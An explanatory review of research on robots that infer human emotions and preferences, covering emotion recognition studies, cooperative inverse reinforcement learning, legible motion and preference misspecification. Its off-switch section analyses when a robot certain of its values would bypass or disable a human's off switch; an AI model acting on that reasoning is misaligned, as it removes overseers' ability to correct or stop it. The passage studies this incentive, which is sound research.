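Leite and colleagues used emotion recognition in the iCat, a chess-playing robot with a cat's face that could change expression. The program estimated from a webcam whether a child was smiling and where the child was looking, and combined this with the state of the game to calculate the probability that the child's feelings were positive, neutral or negative. It had learned from videos of other children playing chess with the iCat, so it was one of the few systems trained on spontaneous behaviour in the setting where the robot would use it.

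*Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of the robot for repeated games at a Portuguese school. When a child seemed unhappy, the robot tried to help by suggesting a move, praising the child, offering encouragement or deliberately playing badly.

In an earlier experiment, 40 children played against the iCat. The robot learned which kinds of support worked for each child in one group, chose its empathic responses at random in another, and gave none in a third. In interviews afterwards, all the children in the adaptive group said the robot knew how they were feeling, compared with 77% in the random group and 50% in the group without empathy.

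The interviews measured whether the robot seemed understanding, which matters for whether children like it, but not whether its estimates were accurate. Half the children believed that it understood them when it gave no empathic response at all. Most children who received random support believed it too, perhaps because "don't worry" fits almost any moment in a game that a child is losing. The percentages suggest groups of 13 or 14, so the adaptive and random groups differed by about three children, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). To measure accuracy, the researchers would have to compare the robot's estimate at a given moment with other evidence, such as the child's own report.

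Obvious errors can still do harm. In another study, people watched a four-minute video of an actor playing a game with an iCat, and trusted the robot less when its empathic reactions did not fit the situation. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) also warned that poorly chosen empathic behaviour may backfire.

In other experiments, a person recognised the emotions. A Nao robot played a quiz with 18 children and adapted its expressions to theirs, but a hidden operator judged each child's valence and arousal. The children were more expressive and reacted more positively than they did with a robot that didn't adapt. This is a reason to want accurate recognition, but the experiment didn't test whether a robot could do it.

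One of the more convincing uses of emotion recognition was a robot arm that moved a basketball hoop to make a game harder or easier. It responded to the player's score and to anxiety estimated from heart, skin and muscle sensors. Of 14 players, 79% reported that they became less anxious and 64% played better. The system had to judge only anxiety, at three levels, and a mistake made the game a little too easy or too hard. A household robot that had to decide whether someone was frightened of it would face a harder problem, and its mistakes would have worse consequences.

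### Emotion as something to learn from

If a robot could read people's reactions reliably, it could use them as feedback without anyone having to press a button. Skillicorn, Alsadhan and colleagues (2017), in *Social Robot Modelling of Human Affective State*, count this among the main reasons to infer emotion, since it would let a robot notice when a person thinks it is doing badly. In an early example, Sony's robot dog AIBO read its user's facial expressions and adjusted its behaviour by Q-learning. It developed a friendly personality with people who were mostly joyful.

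Recognition errors slow learning from this kind of feedback. If each label is correct 80% of the time, a robot using Griffith and colleagues' formula needs three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to be 95% sure of an action. If the labels come from an emotion detector that is correct 60% of the time, it needs a margin of eight.

Even a perfect detector would leave the robot unsure what the emotion was about. If the robot drops an egg and its user laughs, a robot that treats smiles as reward will learn to drop eggs. If the user frowns at the newspaper while the robot pours his coffee, the robot may take the frown as a response to the pouring. Someone who presses a button marked "bad" at least intends to comment on the robot. Detection errors are also unlikely to be random. If the user always squints at small print and the program reads this as anger, the robot will learn to stay away whenever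 he reads, and further observations will reinforce the mistake.

Developmental robotics, in which researchers try to build machines that learn as infants do, including from caregivers, offers a different source of labels. In one experiment, a robotic head made facial expressions for people to copy. It labelled each face it saw with the expression it was making at the time, so nobody else had to label the data. After learning from ten people, it could imitate the expressions of people it had not seen before. It had the most trouble with sadness, because each person expressed it differently.

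Angelica Lim, whose work Robohub describes, wanted robots to learn what to express as well. She defined a robot as "flourishing" when its battery, motors and temperature were normal, and as in distress when something was wrong, such as a motor overheating. A human caregiver responded to these states. If the caregiver comforted the distressed robot in a slow, sorrowful voice, it later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements. If the caregiver scolded it, it later expressed distress in a way that looked like anger.

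Lim and Okuno also looked for what emotional expressions have in common across channels. They described both speech and walking by four measures: speed, intensity, irregularity and extent. A Nao robot trained only on emotional German speech could then recognise 90% of sad walks, 62% of happy ones, 55% of fearful ones and 43% of angry ones. This transfer is impressive, but it also suggests that much of what the robot had learned about sadness was that sad people are slow. It might therefore mistake someone who walks slowly because of age or injury for someone sad.

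The approach avoids a fixed list of universal expressions, and the robot adapts to the people around it. The robot learns how a caregiver behaves, but it cannot check what the caregiver feels.

### Whether expressions show what people feel

The most serious objection to any system that infers feelings from outward signs came from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had argued for years before 2016 that emotions such as anger are not distinct states, each with its own signature in the face, body or brain. In 2014 she and her colleagues asked Himba people in a remote part of Namibia to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles by feeling. The piles did not match Ekman's categories. The difference from Ekman's results may be partly due to method, since earlier studies often gave people a short list of emotion words or stories to match, which makes agreement more likely.

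Cultures also differ in how strongly they like people to show emotion. In a study that Robohub cites, European Canadians preferred smiles at 80% to 100% of full intensity, and Asian Canadians preferred 20% to 60%. A robot trained on one group might mistake the other group's contentment for indifference. People everywhere also hide their feelings, for example by speaking pleasantly to a customer who has made them furious.

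In 2019 Barrett and four colleagues, who began with differing views of emotion, published a review of the evidence on facial expressions. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently. In the studies they reviewed, adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. They concluded that a program may detect a scowl accurately, but that this is not the same as detecting anger.

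The usual reply is that robots don't have to rely on the face alone, because context and other channels can settle what an expression means. Suppose the man scowls 30% of the time when he is angry and 10% of the time when he isn't. If there is a 5% chance that he is angry, a scowl raises it to only 14%. If the robot has just spilled coffee on him and the chance is already 50%, the same scowl raises it to 75%. The iCat used context in a simple way when it took the chess position into account. In this example, the spilled coffee raises the chance of anger more than the scowl does, so the robot mainly needs to understand what has happened.

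In 2016, using context to recognise emotion was still largely a goal. Castellano, Gunes and colleagues, in *Multimodal Affect Recognition for Naturalistic Human-Computer and Human-Robot Interactions*, listed sensitivity to context and the collection of spontaneous expressions among the remaining challenges. Later work supports using context but shows how specific it has to be. Gunes and Churamani (2023), in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, report that programs trained on public collections of faces labelled people as surprised or unhappy when they were concentrating on a work task. Training on recordings of people doing such tasks helped, but the results still varied with the type of task.

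Adding channels does not guarantee accurate recognition either. In a study from 2016 and 2017, Gunes's group measured the heart activity of 30 people playing a memory game and the muscle activity in the arm they played with. The program recognised their arousal and valence poorly. The researchers noticed afterwards that as the game became harder, people visibly tensed their other hand, which rested in their lap and had no sensor. Gunes and Churamani conclude that researchers should study how people express emotion in a particular setting before choosing what to measure, and that a few extra points of accuracy on a standard test matter little.

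The reply falls short mainly because more data does not fix unreliable labels. If onlookers label a concentrating face as angry, a program that combines five channels will learn their mistake. Asking people how they feel is probably the best available check, although they may not know or may not want to say.

### Accuracy and legal limits in 2025 and 2026

Programs have become much better at matching human labels. By 2025 the best ones matched the labels for more than 90% of the images in RAF-DB, a widely used collection of faces from the internet, and about two-thirds of those in AffectNet, a larger and more difficult collection. When AffectNet's creators had two people label the same images, the two agreed on only 61%, so much of the remaining error may lie in the labels. Neither collection includes a record of what the people in the pictures felt.

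Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble lists the main shortcomings of such systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three problems that Barrett and her colleagues identified. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, which would remain a concern even if the systems were accurate.

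The ban does not cover simply detecting a smile, or detecting physical states such as pain and tiredness. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt, but a company that sold schools a chess robot like the iCat would probably break the law. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as high-risk, and people must be told about it. A robot in a European care home might therefore be allowed to read residents' emotions but not those of care assistants.

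## Teaching, asking and signalling between human and robot

A robot that cannot tell from a person's face whether they are annoyed could ask. The person might also notice that the robot has misunderstood and show it what they want. Most methods of learning from demonstrations, however, assumed that the robot only watches and that the person behaves as if nobody were watching.

People who know that a robot is learning from them often behave differently. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, compares them to gymnastics coaches, who simplify and exaggerate a move instead of performing it as they would at the Olympics. Suppose a man making coffee holds up the jar for a few seconds to show the robot which one he uses. A robot that assumes he is making coffee as efficiently as possible may conclude that he likes holding up the jar.

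Someone who makes coffee efficiently is not a good teacher because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. It would be more useful for the person to explain these things, and for the robot to ask what the steam button does and try making a cup itself.

### A shared reward that only the human knows

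Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) describes this kind of exchange as a two-player game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state *s*, the two actions and a hidden parameter θ.

θ represents what the human cares about, such as how much he prefers tea to coffee. He knows its value from the start, and it never changes. The robot begins with only a probability for each possible value. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules do not reward either one directly.

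The best solution is the pair of policies that earns the most reward on average. Finding this pair is extremely hard in most games where players have private information, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. But in CIRL, θ is the human's only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

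A hypothetical coordinator sees everything both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "open the left cupboard if you want tea and the right one if you want coffee". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator uses the result to update the probabilities for θ. The hidden state combines the world state and θ, so 100 world states and 10 values of θ make 1,000 hidden states.

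So the robot does not have to remember the whole history of the game. It can act as well as possible using only the current state and its current belief about θ. The calculation can still be very large, because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule at each step. If the human has 4 possible actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, rules.

### When an expert is a poor teacher

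An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the best demonstration of a task can differ from the best way to do it. A woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

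Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she considers only the value of the two items she makes, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. With no more chances to learn, it does best by acting as if θ were the average of the remaining values, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92.

If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot concludes that she values both equally, so it makes 50 of each, together worth 50. The total is 51.

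The same reasoning gives the full range in which she should make one of each. The totals for her three options are

$$\text{two staples: } 92(1-\theta), \qquad \text{one of each: } 1 + 50 = 51, \qquad \text{two paperclips: } 92\,\theta$$

Making two staples is better than making one of each only if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so θ must be below 41/92 (about 0.446). Making two paperclips is better only if θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these values she should make one of each, whereas an expert who ignores the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot's responses remain the best ones even if it takes this rule into account, so neither can do better by changing policy alone.

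The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, but the benefit is small. The range covers only 11% of the possible values of θ, and teaching raises the average total over all values from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid where some areas give more reward than others. The human steers the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. In an expert demonstration, the human steers straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. In a teaching demonstration, the human also visits the other high-reward area.

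They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL throughout. Teaching did better on every measure: how much reward the robot missed by not knowing the true reward function, how closely it estimated the rewards, and how well it predicted the behaviour those rewards would produce. The demonstrators were programs designed to teach this particular learning algorithm, so the experiment shows how useful good teaching can be but doesn't measure how well people teach.

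Teaching worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate β. At β = 0, the robot assumes that people act at random and learns nothing from them. At a very high β, it expects only the best path for each reward function, and many reward functions share the same best path. At an intermediate β, it expects some imperfection and can learn more from the differences between paths.

### Letting a person switch the robot off

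Russell had argued that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason not to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (November 2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when this is true. Their robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

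The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A reliable human would allow the action only if it were good, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. The incentive to wait is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

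If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*, which simplifies to 0.6 − *e*. When the human errs more than 40% of the time, this is less than the 0.2 the robot gets from acting at once. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, waiting is worse than acting at once when the human errs more than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make by acting alone. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever errs.

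The robot also has to treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If lightning had a 40% chance of switching it off at random, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the robot would do better to protect itself. The same is true if it treats the person's decision as random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error using noisy rationality, but their β measures how error-prone the human is, with β = 0 meaning perfectly rational. The more common convention is the reverse, with a higher β meaning fewer errors. Under that convention, someone with β = 1 makes the wrong decision 27% of the time in the example above, so the robot should still wait. It should stop waiting if β falls below about 0.41, which corresponds to rising above about 2.5 on their scale.

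A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what to do and the toddler is a poor judge. The danger is that an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way.

Making robots as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem. In simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but were less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result may also fail if the robot can learn about the person's wishes in other ways, because it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

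### Asking and testing

A robot can ask a simple question by proposing an action and waiting for a response. When it can choose between questions, a common approach is to ask the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most.

The most informative question is not always the most useful one. Suppose the breakfast robot gives coffee a 50% probability, tea 30% and juice 20%. The answer to "Would you like coffee?" provides one bit of information on average, while the answer to "Would you like juice?" provides 0.72 bits. But if the robot only has to decide whether to boil water, the juice question is more useful because the robot can decide from either answer. If it asks about coffee and the man says no, there is still a 40% chance that he wants juice.

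A robot can also learn by acting and watching how people respond. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to self-driving cars. A car that stays in its lane learns little about whether the driver beside it is paying attention. If it edges towards that driver's lane, an attentive driver will probably brake, while a distracted one may carry on.

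As Dragan describes the method, the car keeps a probability for each of several driving styles. It chooses the movements that maximise

$$\text{expected reward} + \lambda\,\big(H(b) - \mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big)$$

H measures uncertainty, *b* is the car's current belief about the driver's style, and *b′* is its belief after observing the driver's reaction. λ sets the weight on gaining information relative to making progress. The method adds this term because solving the full POMDP, which would balance the two automatically, takes too much computation.

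Suppose the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that when the car edges over, attentive drivers brake 90% of the time and distracted ones 20%. If the driver brakes, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82%. Otherwise it falls to 11%. On average, the test provides about 0.4 bits of information.

These tests emerged from the formula without the programmers specifying them. In the same way, the car came to inch forward at a four-way stop to see whether another driver would let it through. In simulation and in a user study, active testing identified drivers' styles significantly better than passive observation did. The shared-autonomy robots that used hindsight optimization never tested people this way.

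Such tests can carry risks that the car's objective does not include. Edging towards another car is most dangerous when its driver is distracted, which is the case the test is meant to detect. The other driver also has a different goal and has not agreed to help the car learn. In CIRL, by contrast, both sides receive the same reward.

In related work that Dragan summarises, a car used a reward function learned by IRL to predict how drivers would respond to each of its possible movements. When its objective was for another driver to go first at an intersection, it began to back up, which effectively signalled to the driver to go. In a driving simulator, the car got significantly more reward with this method than when it treated other drivers as moving obstacles.

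### Motion that reveals the robot's goal

People beside a robot have to infer its goals too. The most efficient movement is often hard to interpret early on, because the start of a reach towards one cup looks much like a reach towards the cup next to it. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) described how a robot can make its goal clearer by exaggerating its movements. The paper called a movement predictable if it is what people expect when they already know the goal, and legible if it helps people work out the goal quickly.

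Their method assumes that people infer goals by inverse planning. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups, which are each 10 units from its hand and 40 degrees apart. If the hand moves 4 units straight towards that cup, an observer gives it an 80% chance of being the goal, using the earlier detour formula with β = 1. If the hand instead moves 4 units at an angle 20 degrees further to the right, the chance rises to 91%. The whole exaggerated reach is only about 4% longer than the straight one.

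The robot scores each path by the probability an observer would assign to the correct goal while watching the motion, with more weight on the early part. It starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. In some situations the score keeps rising as the path becomes stranger, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient the path could be.

The experiment used data from 297 of the 320 people recruited online. Each person watched a video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they felt sure which goal it was. The path had seven versions, from the most direct to a very exaggerated one with a limit of 320. Earlier correct answers earned more points. Every path with a limit of at least 20 did significantly better than the direct one, and the average score was highest at 40.

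Dragan and Srinivasa had expected scores to fall at higher limits, but the scores did not fall significantly. On very exaggerated paths, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. This may explain the result, because the scores then gave little information about the middle of the path.

In a second study, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then had to choose a goal. They were more accurate and more confident with a limit of 40 than with either the direct path or a limit of 320. At 320 they were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula does not allow for that possibility, because it covers only the goals on its list.

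In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested three kinds of movement with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to identify the cup and gather the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible movements, predictable ones, and ones that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

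People coordinated best with the legible movements and worst with the ones that only avoided collisions. The researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several possible collision-avoiding paths, so this comparison probably exaggerates the problems of ordinary motion planning. The comparison between legible and predictable movements does not have this flaw. People also rated the legible movements as more predictable, apparently because they were easier to work with. Some thought the robot with the confusing movements was searching for something or trying to deceive them.

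A sequence of actions can be informative in the same way. In another project from 2016, a robot chose plans whose first step made the remaining steps easy to guess, even if another plan was slightly shorter. Dragan reports that this helped people coordinate with the robot, both online and in person.

Robots can also guide people without communicating anything. When people take an object from a robot, they often choose a grip that suits the handover, then have to twist their arm or change grip to put the object down. A robot handing someone a mug can hold it so that the most comfortable grip for taking it also works well for putting it on a shelf.

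### Agreeing on what actions mean

The main objection to CIRL is that its best solution requires the human and the robot to agree beforehand on what each action means. The imaginary coordinator gives the human a rule for every situation, which no real person receives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could program both sides to follow one policy, and left the problem to later work.

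*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object's colour, but the reverse works just as well if both sides expect it, so neither code is mathematically better. If the human uses one code and the robot the other, every request fails.

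One proposal was to base the code between human and robot on how people usually teach. In this version of CIRL, the human is noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose actions with higher value, and an action's value includes its effect on what the robot believes. The robot uses the same model to interpret the human's actions. A program computes the two policies together so that they are consistent.

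In one example, a woman wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes start with chopping tomatoes and slicing bread, but only the salad contains spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. The robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was learning would have added spinach. With standard IRL, the robot sees the same actions but never corrects its mistake.

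Fisac and colleagues then simulated the task with four possible recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right one:

| How rational the simulated human is | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| CIRL with teaching | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching helped much less at β = 1, where the human's choices were so erratic that they carried little information. The simulated humans also behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which real people will not. The red and blue buttons still allow two codes. People tend to settle on the obvious one, but the method does not explain how a robot would recognise it.

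*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), also gave CIRL a faster method of calculation. Because the human knows θ, a program can work out her best response to each of the robot's plans without considering every rule she might follow. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the calculation time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than a fifth of a second.

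The new method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided the robot knows how her choices depend on the value of each action. In simulations with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always made the right recipe, while the standard IRL pair failed up to half the time. The simulated humans also learned to signal by waiting. When the choice was between a sandwich and tomato soup, someone who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, and someone who wanted a sandwich did nothing.

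Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether people teach in this way. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, each cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. The CIRL robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08). It did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two to four. Ten of the twelve people preferred the CIRL robot.

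The researchers told people which robot expected them to teach, so the study does not show that people and robots would work out a code by themselves. But many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with both robots. This suggests that some teaching comes naturally, at least in a two-step task.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

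Researchers now often call CIRL and related models assistance games. The largest practical advance was *AssistanceZero*, which scaled the approach from a few recipes to building tasks in the video game Minecraft. Its assistant does not know in advance what the person wants to build, but people still finished buildings in fewer actions with its help.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage to the off-switch problem in which the human first tells the robot about her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot uses many such comparisons to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. It then makes the new recipe, keeps to the old one or lets her decide.

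"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of her preferences should never defer to her. The robot therefore has to be uncertain to have a reason to defer, although uncertainty is not always enough. If communicating takes any time or effort, a robot that is certain should not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it would be asking a question whose answer it thinks it knows.

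Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 comparisons containing some errors. When the robot used only a single best estimate of the human's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred to the human. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that also estimated its uncertainty. The three methods led to similar decisions, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty seems useful.

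They count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This is a broad definition, since a robot that changes a risotto without asking has not necessarily stopped anyone from turning it off. Their proofs also assume that the human and the robot start out agreeing on how likely each set of preferences is, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Most developers of language models have used RLHF instead of solving assistance games. RLHF's preference models usually give each answer a single score with no estimate of uncertainty, much like the robot that never deferred. The off-switch result applies to a machine that calculates the expected value of each option and chooses the highest, so it does not show that a language model trained on those scores would resist being switched off.

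## When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Real people make mistakes that a robot's model of them leaves out, and how much this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

Noisy rationality allows for random slips. If a man who prefers tea picks up coffee by mistake on a quarter of mornings, a robot that watches for long enough will still work out that he prefers tea. A systematic error goes the same way each time, so it doesn't average out. Someone who always expects a five-week job to take two weeks will keep missing deadlines, and watching them miss more won't show the robot that they wanted to meet them.

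Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this distinction exact. They proved that, given unlimited data, a robot that assumes noisy rationality will still learn which policies are best for a person as long as the person's best action in every situation is also their most likely one. The robot may still rank the worse options incorrectly. The guarantee fails if a worse action is the most likely one in some situation. A robot that assumes perfect choice has no such guarantee for any kind of error.

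### Temptation and false beliefs

Suppose the care assistant walks out to lunch. A salad is worth 10 to her and is 5 minutes away. A doughnut is worth 6, and the shop is on the way, 3 minutes from where she starts. Like many people, she gives extra weight to whatever she can have soon, so the pull of each option is its value divided by (1 + delay):

| | Salad | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 10 / (1 + 5) = 1.67 | 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 |
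| At the shop door | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33 | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 |

A person sets out for a salad but eats a doughnut, because her preference switches when she is two minutes from the shop. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The standard discount factor in a Markov decision process can't produce this switch, because it reduces value by the same proportion every minute. With a factor of 0.9 per minute, waiting two minutes longer for the salad reduces its value from 10 to 8.1 relative to the doughnut's 6, so she would prefer the salad at any distance. A robot that ignores her bias will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and may start bringing them to her.

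In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built such errors into the inference. They divided value by (1 + *k* × delay), where *k* measures how strongly the person favours the near future, and described two types of biased people. A "naive" person does not foresee the temptation and gives in, while a "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program used Bayes' rule to jointly infer what someone values, what they believe, which type they are, the size of *k*, and how random their choices are.

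The program was tested on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one scenario, a walker heads for the café but turns into the doughnut branch beside the route, although the other branch was closer to her starting point. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the closer branch. The program concludes that either her choices are very random or she gave in to temptation. If she gave in to temptation, then with the delays above and a doughnut worth 6, the salad must be worth more than about 9, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

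In another scenario, the walker takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnuts. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The program keeps both explanations, and gives noodles a high value only to the extent that she is likely to have believed the shop was open.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with the judgments of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she yielded to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation lower.

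The third experiment tested preferences directly. Fifty people saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54%) agreed, which could easily be chance. Counting her choices would favour doughnuts, but only 23 people reached that conclusion.

These results show that the program reasons somewhat like a human onlooker, but the walkers were invented, so there were no real person's values to check its conclusions against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

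### Becoming surer of the wrong answer

A model is misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers matches how the data arise. Steinhardt's January 2017 post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. More data does not help, because no straight line is correct, and the best-fitting one depends on which part of the curve the data come from. This differs from overfitting, where a model mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones and more data fixes the problem. The robot's model was also misspecified when the man reached for sugar, because its list of goals contained only cups.

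The assistant's lunches show how a robot can become falsely certain. Suppose the robot assumes noisy rationality with β = 0.25 and considers two possibilities: the salad is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 6, or the reverse. Each doughnut she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by exp(0.25 × 4), or about 2.7. The robot is 99.3% sure after five such lunches and more than 99.99% sure after ten.

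Now suppose the robot compares a genuine preference for doughnuts with a preference for salad combined with temptation. The first predicts a doughnut 73% of the time and the second 66%, so five doughnuts raise the probability of a genuine preference only from 50% to 62%. The robot avoids a confident mistake, but each further lunch like these is weak evidence and still supports the wrong explanation. It would learn more from seeing her cross the road to avoid the shop.

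A month later, Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), ran a similar test with procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that allowed only for random slips assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the program attributed the whole sequence to randomness and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

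Long-term goals can make people's values hard to infer even when they have no biases. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that identifies the goal but makes small errors about the plan may predict less accurately, so choosing the better predictor can mean choosing the program that is wrong about the person's values. The mistake becomes visible when a short cut to the goal appears and the person stops doing the boring work.

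Steinhardt and Evans acknowledged that the details of how someone works could reveal what they are working towards. But they noted that simpler models had sometimes predicted better than ones closer to the real mechanism. Long-term aims are also hard to infer from the usual data. Companies have short records of many people, and their longer records mainly cover online activity. These may show a student reading course notes every day, but not the exam she passed or the job she got as a result.

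Even a model that predicts a person's behaviour well might be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans described Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in almost any situation, yet most people would not want a robot to offer him cigarettes. One suggestion was to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, but nobody had turned this into a practical method.

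### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

The natural next step is to let the robot work out people's biases as well as their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never provide enough information to determine both.

They divided a person into a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The robot sees only the policy that results, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. The assistant who eats a doughnut every day could be any of these people:

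- She likes doughnuts best and plans perfectly, so her reward function is R.
- She dislikes doughnuts most of all and always does what is worst for her. Her reward function is −R, and her planner reverses it.
- She has no preferences. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces doughnut-eating whatever the reward.
- She likes salad best and gives in to temptation.

Watching the person in more environments cannot resolve this ambiguity, though it can resolve the ambiguity that remains when a person chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their robot complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, and all the explanations still fitted. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

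Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair. Every pair must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The pair with no preferences is hardly any longer than this minimum, since it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. The reversed pair is almost exactly as long as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

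A realistic explanation also has to specify details such as how strongly doughnuts tempt her and which of her beliefs are wrong. This probably makes it longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that it is longer, citing the variety of human biases and how often people disagree about what is rational. Their result that simplicity cannot separate R from −R doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language.

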